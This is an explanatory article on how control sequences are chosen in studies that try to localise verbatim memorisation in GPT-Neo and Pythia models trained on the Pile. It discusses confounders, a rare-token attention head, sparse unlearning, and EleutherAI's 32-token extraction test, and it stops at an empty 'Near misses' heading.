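# Choosing non-memorised control sequences in memorisation studies of Pythia and the Pile

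## What memorisation studies compare, and why the control text matters

Large language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorisation. Typical cases are software licences, Bible verses and web page boilerplate, but models can also reproduce private details and copyrighted prose. Several research groups have tried to find where in a model the memorised text is stored, a task usually called localisation. Many of them run the model on sequences it can reproduce (memorised sequences) and others from the same corpus that it cannot (control sequences), then look for internal parts that behave differently on the two groups.

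If a handful of weights held a memorised passage, a developer could delete a leaked address or a copyrighted page by changing only those weights. But results so far conflict on where memorised text is stored. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, note that one earlier study placed it in the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and another in the attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Their own experiments led them to doubt that dedicated storage exists. The choice of control sequences may account for some of this disagreement. If the controls differ from the memorised text in ways other than not being memorised, a study can locate one of those differences instead of memorisation.

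### Tokens, loss and the parts of a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that 50 tokens of the Pile, the corpus used in most of this research, come to about 25 words or 127 characters on average. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, its numerical parameters, to raise the probability of the token that does come next.

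The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. It is zero when the model was certain and right, and it grows as the correct token becomes less expected. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Suppose that the model reads a prefix (the tokens given to it) and then assigns the *m* tokens of the true continuation the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_m$, each in light of everything before it. Then

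$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\bar{L}}, \qquad \bar{L} = \frac{-\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 - \dots - \ln p_m}{m}$$

If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2; at one tenth it would be 10. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) explains perplexity as the number of next tokens that are plausible under the model at each step.

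To generate text, a program picks a next token, appends it and runs the model again. Greedy decoding is a convenient test for memorisation because it always picks the most likely token, so a given prefix has exactly one continuation. The Pythia studies usually count a sequence as memorised if greedy decoding from its first 32 tokens produces the next 32 exactly.

The models studied are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Both read from the residual stream, a running sum that passes from layer to layer, and add their output back to it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports that MLP blocks hold about two thirds of the parameters. A small model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 heads to compare, and the largest Pythia model has 1,440. The smallest Pythia model has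 about 12,000 MLP neurons, and the larger ones have hundreds of thousands. With that many heads and neurons, almost any consistent difference between two groups of text is likely to show up in at least one of them.

### The Pile, GPT-Neo and Pythia

The Pile is a public training corpus from EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) describe it in *The Pile* as 825 GiB of English text from 22 component datasets. The largest is a filtered web crawl of 227 GiB, and the smallest, the Enron company's emails, is under 1 GiB. Others hold biomedical articles, books, GitHub code, US court opinions, patent backgrounds, chat logs and school-style mathematics problems. The compilers gave extra weight to the components they thought best, so one pass over the Pile includes English Wikipedia three times and the biomedical articles twice. A Wikipedia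 sentence therefore occurs three times even if no other page quotes it.

An early attack on GPT-2, whose training text is not public, found only about 600 memorised examples in a 40 GB corpus, each confirmed by hand. Carlini and colleagues later studied GPT-Neo, a family of models that predates Pythia and was trained on the Pile, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the largest is also called GPT-J). Because the Pile was available, they could prompt GPT-J with the actual openings of training passages, and they found that it had memorised at least 1% of the Pile.

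Access to the corpus matters even more for the control group. A passage that a closed model fails to reproduce may never have been in its training data, and a study that used such passages as controls would mix up unmemorised text with unseen text. With a public corpus, researchers can draw controls from text that was in training. They can also check how many copies of each passage there are, how common its tokens are and which component of the corpus it came from.

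The Pythia suite adds a record of training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes: 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. Every model in a series processed the same data in the same order, in contexts of 2,048 tokens, and the team released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) for each. GPT-Neo's models, by contrast, differ slightly from one another in their data, data order and checkpoints. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) chose Pythia for its checkpoints, its training data and the existing exhaustive lists of its duplicated and memorised sequences.

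Each Pythia model comes in two versions, and both complicate the choice of controls. The standard version trained on about 300 billion tokens, but the Pile has 334 billion in Pythia's tokenisation. Roughly a tenth of the corpus may therefore never have been used to train these models, and a control drawn from the raw Pile could fall in that tenth. Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to use the released data loader, which reconstructs each model's training data batch by batch. For the deduplicated version, removing near-duplicate documents left 207 billion tokens, and the model again trained on about 300 billion. That is about one and a half passes, so nearly half of the deduplicated text was used twice.

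### What a fair comparison requires

If an attention head responds more strongly to memorised sequences than to controls, the difference is evidence about memorisation only when the two groups are alike in everything else that affects the head's response. A covariate is any property of a sequence, other than being memorised, that may differ between the groups. It becomes a confounder when it both differs between the groups and affects the measurement.

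In an invented example, a researcher scores one head's response to each of 100 memorised sequences and 100 controls. The head responds only to rare words. It scores 10 on any sequence that contains one and 2 on any other, whether or not the sequence is memorised. By chance, 80 of the memorised sequences contain a rare word, but only 20 of the controls do.

| Group | With a rare word | Without | Mean score |
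|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, all | 80 | 20 | 8.4 |
| Control, all | 20 | 80 | 3.6 |
| Memorised, matched | 20 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Control, matched | 20 | 20 | 6.0 |

On the full sample, the head scores more than twice as high on memorised text as on non-memorised text, and the researcher concludes that it is a "memorisation head". Pairing each memorised sequence with a control of the same kind leaves 40 pairs, and the difference disappears. Switching the head off to make the model forget memorised text would have damaged its handling of rare words.

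Statisticians call this repair matching. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, defines it broadly as any method that aims to balance the distribution of covariates in a treated group and a control group. The treatment in her field might be a drug or a training scheme, but here it is memorisation. Her advice to match on a generous list of covariates carries over well, because leaving out an important confounder can bias the result badly, while including an unnecessary covariate does little harm. Researchers should also choose the matched groups without looking at the outcome, which here means before seeing how any head responds.

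However, matching balances unmeasured covariates only to the extent that they correlate with the measured ones. It also discards data. Stuart describes a 1947 study that began with 671 treated people and 523 controls but found only 23 pairs that matched exactly on six characteristics.

The same reasoning applies when testing whether a model has memorised a text at all. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) require controls that match the tested text in source, format, length and any other feature that can affect the score. They take their controls from outside the training data to measure how often a model produces text that it cannot have memorised. In a localisation study, the controls should come from inside the training data, so that the two groups do not differ in whether the model was trained on them.

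### Five properties that can mislead

The most obvious property to match is duplication count, the number of times a sequence occurs in the corpus. Carlini and colleagues found that the share of sequences a model can reproduce rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. Without matching, the memorised group will therefore tend to contain more heavily duplicated text than the control group, and researchers may mistake a component that handles stock phrases for one that stores memorised sequences.

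Real models have components that respond to token rarity, the property in the invented example. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) describes neurons in the last MLP layer that have an outsized effect on the prediction of infrequent tokens. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) singled out an attention head in GPT-Neo that attends mostly to rare tokens. A rarity effect need not be confined to one place, though. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) examined Pythia models and found no dedicated heads feeding their rare-token neurons. The imbalance can also run in the opposite direction from the example. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026), the unmemorised sequences tended to have the less frequent tokens. Such a confounder could hide a real memorisation component as easily as it could suggest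 a false one. The two groups overlapped a good deal in that study, so it is possible to find memorised and unmemorised sequences with similar token frequencies.

A difference in domain, the kind of text a sequence comes from, can by itself produce a "localisation". Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in Pythia that respond almost only to French, to Go code or to US patent text. If half the memorised group were code and the controls were all prose, a code neuron would separate the two groups well, whether or not it had any role in memorisation. Gurnee and colleagues also show that the choice of negative examples determines what a search finds. For example, a search that compares politicians' names with random tokens cannot distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people in general.

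*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports visibly different medians for memorised and unmemorised Pile text, both in perplexity and in number of duplicates. Models also have neurons that track confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) identifies neurons that push a model's output towards or away from plain token frequencies, and these could respond to any predictable text, memorised or not. Matching on perplexity is problematic because memorising a sequence lowers its perplexity, and Stuart warns against matching on anything that the treatment may have changed.

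The last of the five is length, which affects nearly every measurement but is also the easiest to deal with.

### Length

Average loss varies more among 20-token sequences than among 200-token sequences, so short sequences are overrepresented at both ends of a ranking by average loss. The first tokens of a sequence also have little context to predict them from, and they count for more in a short average. Ranking by total loss does not remove the effect of length, because the total grows with every token.

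Exact reproduction depends even more steeply on length, because every token has to be right. If greedy decoding got each token right 90% of the time, independently, it would reproduce a 10-token continuation in 35% of cases and a 50-token one in about 0.5%. A model can therefore reproduce a short, predictable continuation without having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues tested this with OLMo 2, a newer model whose training data is public. On Wikipedia text, it reproduced 10-token continuations from outside its training data about 24% as often as those from inside it.

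The length of the prefix also affects which sequences count as memorised. In a test set weighted towards text that is duplicated many times, Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of sequences from the 6-billion-parameter model with a 50-token prefix, and 65% with a 450-token prefix. A passage used as a control in a study with short prefixes could therefore count as memorised in a study with longer ones.

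Recall also depends on the prefix's position. Xu and colleagues trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch, with book excerpts planted in the data a known number of times. Recall was best when the prefix came from the start of the context window, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. It dropped sharply when the prefix began further in, and longer prefixes recovered only part of the loss. At the start of the window, longer prefixes reduced recall in the two smaller models, whereas Carlini and colleagues found that they increased recall in GPT-Neo. Xu and colleagues connect their result to earlier evidence that the first tokens in the window receive a disproportionate share of attention. If so, those tokens influence a head's average behaviour more on a short sequence than on a long one.

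Researchers can avoid most of this by cutting every sequence to the same size. Biderman and colleagues tested only the first 64 tokens of each training context, 32 as prefix and 32 as continuation, "to avoid potential covariate effects". Prashanth and colleagues use the same 64-token window. Stoehr and colleagues use 100 tokens, split into 50 and 50, and compute the loss on the last 50 alone. Both schemes make length identical in the two groups before any matching. Taking the first 64 tokens also fixes position, because every window starts at the beginning of a training context. A study that takes its windows from arbitrary points has to balance position separately.

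Two sequences with the same number of tokens can still contain different amounts of text, because the ratio of tokens to bytes varies among the Pile's components. For example, 64 tokens of source code and 64 tokens of a court opinion can differ in length when measured in bytes. Matching control sequences to memorised ones by domain should remove most of that difference.

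## The GPT-Neo paragraph study and its rare-token attention head

Stoehr and colleagues studied GPT-Neo 125M and concluded that memorisation is spread over many parts of the model, but that the rare-token attention head stands out. All their paragraphs are 100 tokens long, but they do not report matching the memorised and control groups on anything else. They compare the two groups in several ways, and the unmatched controls affect some results much more than others.

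### The two groups of paragraphs

The paragraphs come from a set that Carlini and colleagues had drawn from the Pile, with a count of how often each one occurs there. Stoehr and colleagues first dropped every paragraph that contained one of ten keywords that were unusually common in the set, such as "TripAdvisor", "href", "copyright" and "manuscript". They then dropped any paragraph in which fewer than half of the tokens were unique, mainly to exclude stretches of white space. That left 13,450 paragraphs. (The paper puts the source set at 10,000 paragraphs, which cannot be its full size if more than that survived the filters.)

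The model then received the first 50 tokens of each paragraph and generated 50 more by greedy decoding. The researchers counted how many generated tokens matched the true text before the first mismatch. The 442 paragraphs in which all 50 matched became the memorised group, and the 12,422 with at most 10 matching tokens became the controls. The remaining 586 belonged to neither group.

Leaving out the paragraphs in the middle makes the groups cleaner, but it also widens any other difference that correlates with exact reproduction. Selecting paragraphs on which the model makes an error within 11 tokens largely amounts to selecting paragraphs that are hard for it to predict. The filters do not correct this, because they apply to both groups alike. At best they remove some heavily copied boilerplate, such as software licences, that would otherwise have enlarged the memorised group.

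Neither the main text nor the appendix reports matching the groups on duplication count, token rarity or perplexity. The duplication counts were available. The most frequent paragraph occurs 40,382 times, and the appendix plots the counts for the whole dataset, though not for each group. The README for the code (Stoehr, 2024, *Localizing and Controlling Paragraph Level Recitation*) lists a file of "some paragraphs that are memorized" but mentions no file of controls, so anyone checking how well the groups were balanced would have to rebuild the control group from the original set.

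The appendix gives five memorised paragraphs as representative examples. Two are HTML from web pages, two are newsletter sign-up forms and one is a baseball trademark notice. All five look like boilerplate that many pages share. A later section covers code because it is common in this dataset.

Some of the 442 paragraphs may not be memorised. Carlini and colleagues gave their evaluation set to GPT-2, which did not train on the Pile, and it completed about 6% of the examples correctly, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The filter for unique tokens should remove some of these, but probably not all.

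### Gradients by layer

The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight measures how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Stoehr and colleagues computed it for every weight and then summarised the results by component, where each component is one weight matrix. Each attention head has four of these. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on from them. With 12 heads and two more matrices in the MLP block, each layer has 50 components, and the 12 layers have 600. Each component's score was the largest absolute gradient of any weight in it. They averaged these scores over 50 memorised paragraphs and, separately, over 50 controls.

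Gradients were larger overall for the controls, which the researchers expected because the model assigns that text a lower probability. They were more surprised that, for memorised paragraphs, more of the gradient was in the lower layers, in both attention and MLP blocks.

The paper is not quite consistent about this second result. According to the abstract, memorised paragraphs have larger gradients in the lower layers than non-memorised ones, but the caption of the main figure says their gradients are smaller there. The appendix suggests a way to reconcile the two. It says that memorised paragraphs have less gradient in total and that the lower layers tend to have the higher values, which could mean that the lower layers have a larger share of a smaller total.

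The appendix also sorts paragraphs into four bands by the number of matching tokens (0 to 10, 11 to 29, 30 to 49, and 50). The pattern shifts smoothly from one band to the next.

### What a difference in loss does to the gradients

The overall size of the gradients follows almost directly from the loss, whether or not the model has memorised anything. Before it assigns probabilities, the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. The probability of token $i$ is $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If $c$ is the correct token, the loss is

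$$L = -\ln p_c = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to one logit gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The correct token contributes $1 - p_c$ in absolute value, and all the others together contribute the same amount, because their probabilities sum to $1 - p_c$. So

$$\sum_i |p_i - y_i| = 2(1 - p_c)$$

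At $p_c = 0.95$ this is 0.1, and at $p_c = 0.3$ it is 1.4, which is 14 times as much.

The gradient on any weight $w$, in any layer, starts from these values:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial w}$$

If every $p_i - y_i$ were 14 times larger for one passage than for another, and nothing else differed, the gradient of every weight would also be 14 times larger. A researcher would find "smaller gradients on memorised text" even if the low-loss group contained only simple, predictable sentences.

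The gap in the actual study was probably smaller. The five memorised paragraphs in the appendix have average losses between 0.26 and 1.07, so the correct token's geometric mean probability ranges from 0.77 down to 0.34. Greedy decoding picks the correct token whenever it is the most likely one, even if its probability is modest.

A common factor cannot explain the pattern across layers, though, because it multiplies every layer alike and leaves the lower layers' share of the total unchanged. That share could change if the terms $\partial z_i / \partial w$ differ. These depend on the text and could differ for code, rare words or much-copied boilerplate as well as for memorised passages. The share could also change because of the mix of tokens behind the average. Most of the 50 tokens in a control paragraph contribute to the gradient, whereas in a memorised paragraph most of the gradient comes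 from the few tokens that the model does not predict with high probability, and these may be of a particular kind.

The layer pattern is therefore the more interesting of the two results, but a covariate could still explain it. The smooth shift across the four bands does not rule this out, because loss must also change from band to band, and duplication probably does too. Dividing each layer's score by the total over all layers would remove the factor common to all layers. Ruling out the other explanations would require controls that resemble the memorised paragraphs in loss, text type and number of copies.

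### The contrastive objective

To isolate what is special about memorised paragraphs, Stoehr and colleagues brought the controls into the calculation itself. They defined a quantity to minimise:

$$\text{CO}(\theta) = -L(x^{\text{mem}}; \theta) + D_{\text{KL}}(x^{\text{control}}; \theta, \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's current weights and $\theta_0$ for its original ones. Minimising the first term raises the loss on a memorised paragraph, which makes the model less likely to reproduce it. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises any change in the model's predictions on a batch of controls. The researchers repeated the calculation for 50 memorised paragraphs, each with randomly drawn controls, and combined the gradients.

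The highest-scoring component was the value matrix of head 2 in layer 1. (Numbering starts at zero, so this is the third head in the second layer.) It had also scored highest with the plain gradients.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. At the original weights, the model's predictions have not yet changed, so the divergence is zero. This is the lowest value a divergence can take, and a smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum. If the researchers took the gradients at the original weights, as their description suggests, the controls contributed nothing to the scores. The "contrastive" scores would then be the gradients on memorised text with the sign reversed, and taking absolute values removes the reversal. The controls start to affect the gradients only after the first step of an edit.

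This step finds the weights to which memorised text is most sensitive, but other text may be just as sensitive to them. To find out, one would have to compute the same scores on matched controls and see whether head 2 still stood out.

### Does the head attend to rare tokens more in memorised text?

In single paragraphs, Stoehr and colleagues noticed that head 2 responded strongly to distinctive words such as "Subscribe" and "Washington" and hardly at all to a neighbouring full stop or "of". To test this more widely, they ranked the 50 prefix tokens of each paragraph by frequency, from 0 for the rarest to 49 for the most common, and added up the attention that each head gave to each rank when the model generates its first new token. For head 2, the correlation between rank and attention was -0.97, stronger than for any other head they compared.

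The correlation covers all 13,450 paragraphs in the dataset, of which only 442 (3.3%) are memorised. It would barely have changed if head 2 had ignored rare tokens in those 442. The correlation is good evidence that the head attends to rare tokens in Pile text generally, but it cannot show that the head does so more when the model is reproducing memorised text.

Even a mild preference for rare tokens can produce a correlation close to -1, because adding up attention over thousands of paragraphs averages out the noise. Tied ranks may also exaggerate the correlation. Tokens with the same frequency in a prefix share a rank, which leaves the highest ranks unused and tends to lower the totals at the common end for any head. The comparison between heads is therefore more informative than the -0.97 itself.

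A direct test would compare memorised paragraphs with controls whose prefixes contain equally rare tokens in similar positions. Let $R(x)$ be the share of the head's attention that goes to the five rarest tokens in the prefix of paragraph $x$. The test would subtract the average of $R$ over the controls from its average over the memorised paragraphs. If the head gave 60% of its attention to those tokens in both groups, the difference would be zero, however strong the overall correlation. Even a positive difference would not show that recitation depends on the head. That would also require switching the head off and checking that this degrades memorised continuations more than equally predictable ones that the model has not memorised.

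Heads of this kind also appear in models performing tasks other than recitation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied models that translate English into Russian, German or French. In every model, the most important head in the first layer attended most to the least frequent words in the sentence. In models trained on film subtitles, this head picked out the rarest token in 66% of cases and one of the two rarest in 83%, excluding sentences made up entirely of very common words.

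GPT-2 small, a model much closer to GPT-Neo 125M, shows something similar. It also has 12 layers of 12 heads. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) broke the attention score in its first layer into six terms and found one that depends almost entirely on the token receiving the attention. For head 7, this term had a correlation of -0.68 with the token's frequency in a large web corpus. They computed the term from the model's weights alone, so this part of the score favours rare tokens whatever the passage. The same head also scored highest at linking the pieces of split words, such as "sap" and "iens", which is a general language function. Huang and colleagues likewise note that attention to rare tokens occurs in transformers that have never seen the sequence in question.

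Some evidence, however, suggests a link between rare-token attention and memorisation. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019), a follow-up from the group behind the translation study, measured how much each token affects the model's internal representation of the others. In language models, rare tokens had an extreme influence at every layer. This influence disappeared when the researchers retrained the translation and language models with 10% of the input tokens randomly replaced. They concluded that the rare-word head was "likely due to overfitting", meaning that the model had fitted accidental features of its training data. If so, rare-token attention and memorisation may have a common cause, and Stoehr and colleagues' suggestion that a model might look up a paragraph by "a bag of its rare words" remains plausible. But a head that arose through overfitting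 could still treat memorised and non-memorised text the same way.

The pattern may also be limited to certain layers. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) found no special attention pattern for rare tokens in GPT-2 XL and Pythia in the layers leading up to the final MLP block. This finding is compatible with a rare-token head in an early layer.

### Changing one token of the prefix

Stoehr and colleagues also tested which parts of the prefix made the model recite a paragraph. They replaced each of the prefix's 50 tokens in turn with a random token and let the model continue. In one newsletter sign-up form, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, reduced the number of matching tokens by 45. The altered continuations mostly still made sense. This test compares a paragraph with a nearly identical copy of itself, so differences between the groups do not affect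 it.

They do affect the next result. Averaged over 50 paragraphs from each group, a single replacement disrupted memorised continuations less than non-memorised ones, and the researchers suggested that memorised text is more firmly "baked" into the model. (For the controls they must have compared the output with the model's own original continuation, since controls match so little of the true text.)

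Predictability alone could produce this difference. Greedy decoding changes its output only when another token overtakes the most likely one. If the top token has a probability of 0.95, its nearest rival has at most 0.05, and the gap between their logits is at least $\ln 19$, or about 2.9. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.4. A disturbance that narrows the gap by 1 would therefore change the second continuation but not the first. The researchers give a similar explanation, writing that the less likely controls can easily slip into equally likely paraphrases. Predictable text that the model has not memorised might be just as robust as memorised text.

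### Unlearning with 0.1% of the weights

If the high-gradient weights matter for recitation, changing only those weights should stop it. To test this, Stoehr and colleagues selected the 0.1% of weights with the largest absolute gradients, about 125,000 weights. They froze all the others and took ten optimisation steps on the contrastive objective. They ran the same procedure on all the weights and on a random 0.1%.

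Editing only the selected weights reduced recitation of the memorised paragraphs more than editing all the weights, and it changed the model's continuations of the controls less. Editing the random 0.1% did not achieve the goal at all. In a second experiment, the researchers tried to replace each memorised continuation with one of the altered continuations from the prefix experiment. Editing the selected weights worked about as well as editing all the weights, but replacing a continuation was harder than suppressing it.

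The failure of the random weights is less telling than it seems. The optimiser, Adam, rescales its steps so that at first every weight moves by roughly the same amount $\eta$. To a first approximation, changing a set of weights $S$ therefore lowers the objective by

$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i|$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient on weight $i$. The 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients maximise this sum by definition. They would beat a random 0.1% on any text, including text that the model had never memorised. A more demanding baseline would select the 0.1% using matched controls and then use those weights to unlearn the memorised paragraphs. If that worked equally well, the selected weights would not be specific to memorisation.

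Random weights work well in other settings. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) made an image classifier forget one class of pictures by updating selected weights, random weights or all weights. The three methods gave similar results because most of the gradient was in the last layers whichever weights were updated. A random baseline's performance therefore depends partly on where the gradient is concentrated, which is a separate question from where the model stores information.

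Editing 0.1% of the weights did better than editing all of them, and this result should count for more. The formula above gives no reason to expect it, since the sum over all the weights is even larger. The result suggests that one can suppress recitation by editing a small part of the network, with relatively little effect on other text.

Other evidence supports the study's findings. Parameter gradients, activation gradients and attention patterns all pointed to the same head. Huang and colleagues doubted that memorised text has dedicated storage, but they found signs that a few attention and MLP components in the lower layers of a small Pythia model hold some memorised information. Eichin and colleagues removed most memorisation from Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters by switching off a single head, though not from larger ones.

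Activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another, pointed to different components than the methods that agreed with each other. Those methods were all applied to the same paragraphs, so an imbalance between the groups could skew all their results in the same way.

A successful edit also does not prove that the edited weights store the text. *LACUNA* (2026), a test bed for unlearning methods, cites earlier work by Hase and colleagues in which edits did not depend for their success on targeting the weights that localisation methods had identified. *LACUNA* sets which weights will store a piece of information before training the model on it, which provides a known answer to check against. There is no known answer of this kind for GPT-Neo.

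### A stress test of the unlearned models

Huang and colleagues checked whether unlearning had removed the memorised text. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes how they tested three methods on the same model, GPT-Neo 125M, with 90 memorised sequences. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the memorised text, sparse fine-tuning is the 0.1% edit of Stoehr and colleagues, and neuron pruning removes a small share of the MLP neurons.

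After unlearning, the researchers prompted the model with each sequence's original 50 tokens and then with about 1,000 variants. Some variants started later in the passage or ran up to 20 tokens further into it. Others replaced a single word with a similar one. For each sequence, they recorded the longest match any variant produced. The table gives the average number of memorised tokens the model still reproduced, out of 50.

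| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of sequences that the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56%. Neuron pruning performed better, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text.

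Two examples from gradient ascent show how shallow the change could be. One sequence is a standard notice on unpublished California court opinions. Given the original prompt, the unlearned model started correctly and then broke down partway through a rule number. When the prompt extended just past that point, the model recited the rest of the notice without an error. The other sequence is a block of computer data full of long hexadecimal codes. Cutting a few characters from the start of the prompt brought back the whole continuation. In both cases, unlearning disrupted recitation from the original prompt, but the text remained recoverable with a slightly different one. Sparse fine-tuning's similar scores suggest that it works the same way. If so, the selected 0.1% of weights affect whether a particular prompt triggers the recitation, and much of the memorised text must be stored elsewhere.

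The rise from 22% to 56% probably overstates the effect somewhat. It compares a single prompt with the best of about 1,000, and because those include the original prompt, the best score can't be lower than the original's. The longer prompts also contain part of the answer. A useful check would be to run the same variants on the model before unlearning, using paragraphs it reproduces only in part, such as the 586 that Stoehr and colleagues set aside. This would show how much 1,000 attempts can recover when nothing has been unlearned.

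## The 32-token extraction rule and which Pythia sequences it calls non-memorised

EleutherAI has published lists of the training sequences that each Pythia model reproduced in a standard test. Both Prashanth et al. and Eichin et al. start from these lists. The lists contain only memorised sequences, so the controls have to come from the rest of the training data. How safely those remaining sequences can be treated as non-memorised depends on how the test worked.

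### How EleutherAI made the lists

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, wanted to predict what a large model would memorise from smaller or partly trained ones. Pythia trained on about 146 million sequences of 2,049 tokens. Running a model over all of that text would cost about a third as much computation as training it, so the researchers kept to the opening 64-token window, split 32 and 32. A model's memorisation score on a sequence was the share of the 32 generated tokens that were right:

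$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32} \mathbf{1}(S_{32+i} = G_{32+i})$$

Here $S$ is the true sequence, $G$ is the generated one, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two tokens agree and 0 otherwise. A sequence counts as memorised only if its score is exactly 1.

The score compares tokens position by position, so a close copy can score low if one extra or missing token shifts everything after it. In an invented example from the paper, the true text continues "They are on trial for tax fraud" and the model writes "Are they really on trial for tax". None of these tokens count as correct, although most of the words are the same.

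The 12B model memorised 1.62% of the sequences, or about 2.4 million. The counts for the other sizes can be calculated from the precision and recall given in the paper. Precision is the share of a smaller model's memorised sequences that the 12B model also memorised, and recall is the share of the 12B model's memorised sequences that the smaller model also memorised. Both have the overlap as their numerator, so dividing recall by precision gives the smaller model's count as a fraction of the 12B model's. For the 1B model this is 0.512 / 0.931, or 55%.

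| Model | Share of sequences memorised | Number (millions) | On the 12B list but not on this one (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.33% | 0.49 | 1.90 |
| 160M | 0.49% | 0.72 | 1.68 |
| 410M | 0.69% | 1.01 | 1.42 |
| 1B | 0.89% | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| 1.4B | 0.97% | 1.42 | 1.05 |
| 2.8B | 1.17% | 1.71 | 0.81 |
| 6.9B | 1.46% | 2.13 | 0.48 |
| 12B | 1.62% | 2.37 | – |

These estimates are for the standard models. The deduplicated ones memorised slightly less.

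The last column shows that the label depends on the model as well as the sequence. Over a million sequences would be eligible as controls for the 1B model but count as memorised for the 12B model. Conversely, about 12% of the sequences that count as memorised for the 6.9B model, some 250,000, do not for the 12B model. The label also changes during training. Of the sequences that the 12B model could reproduce about six sevenths of the way through, it could no longer reproduce 6% at the end, so the controls can include sequences that the same model had recently memorised.

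Part of the analysis by Prashanth and colleagues avoids labelling individual controls. They took a random 3% of the Pile and estimated the distribution of unmemorised text by subtracting the memorised part. If a share $m$ of all sequences is memorised, then

$$f_{\text{unmem}} = \frac{f_{\text{all}} - m\,f_{\text{mem}}}{1 - m}$$

where each $f$ is the distribution of some property, such as perplexity. This works for describing text, but a localisation study needs actual sequences to run through the model.

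### One window and one prefix

The test uses a definition from Carlini and colleagues. A string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if some *k*-token prefix that precedes it in the training data makes the model produce it by greedy decoding. One successful prefix is enough to show that a string is extractable, but showing that it is not requires every such prefix in the corpus to fail. A licence paragraph may follow hundreds of different openings, and Biderman and colleagues tested only the occurrences that fell in the position their test covered. A sequence's presence on their list is therefore much better evidence that it is memorised than its absence is evidence that it is not.

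The test also skipped 97% of every training sequence. An unlisted sequence could contain a Bible chapter, starting at token 500, that the model reproduces perfectly. A researcher who analyses a later stretch of an unlisted sequence therefore has no information about whether that stretch is memorised.

Whether a sequence counts as memorised also depends on prefix length. Carlini and colleagues found that longer prefixes extract more text from GPT-Neo. They drew a separate sample for each length, so they did not observe individual passages changing label. But if the samples are comparable, nearly half of the passages that fail with a 50-token prefix would succeed with a 450-token one. The proportion should be lower for ordinary controls, which are less heavily duplicated than that test set.

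*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that lengthening the prefix is not enough to extract an arbitrary passage. A longer prefix reveals more only if the model has memorised more. For Pythia's lists, the prefix cannot be extended backwards, because the tested window starts at the beginning of a training sequence. A researcher who uses 64 tokens of context therefore has to test tokens 65 to 96 instead of 33 to 64.

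Carlini and colleagues tried two other variations. They found slightly more memorised text with beam search, which tracks many candidate continuations instead of one. They found considerably more when they counted any output that occurs somewhere in the training set, even if it did not follow that particular prompt there. The second result complicates localisation, because a control sequence counts as non-memorised even if the model responds to its prefix by reproducing a different training document.

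Huang and colleagues drew 1 million random 128-token sequences from the deduplicated Pile and prompted the deduplicated 6.9B model with substrings from each one. They counted a sequence as memorised if any substring of up to 32 tokens made the model produce at least the next 32 tokens. About 9,000 sequences (0.9%) met this criterion.

The 0.9% found with this rule is below the 1.46% estimated above for the standard 6.9B model, even though the rule would be expected to find more memorised text than a single fixed window. Deduplication probably explains part of the gap. Huang and colleagues also excluded prompts that already contained the first eight tokens of the continuation, which removes much repetitive text, such as a phrase copied many times. A sequence can therefore count as memorised under either rule but not the other.

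### Near misses

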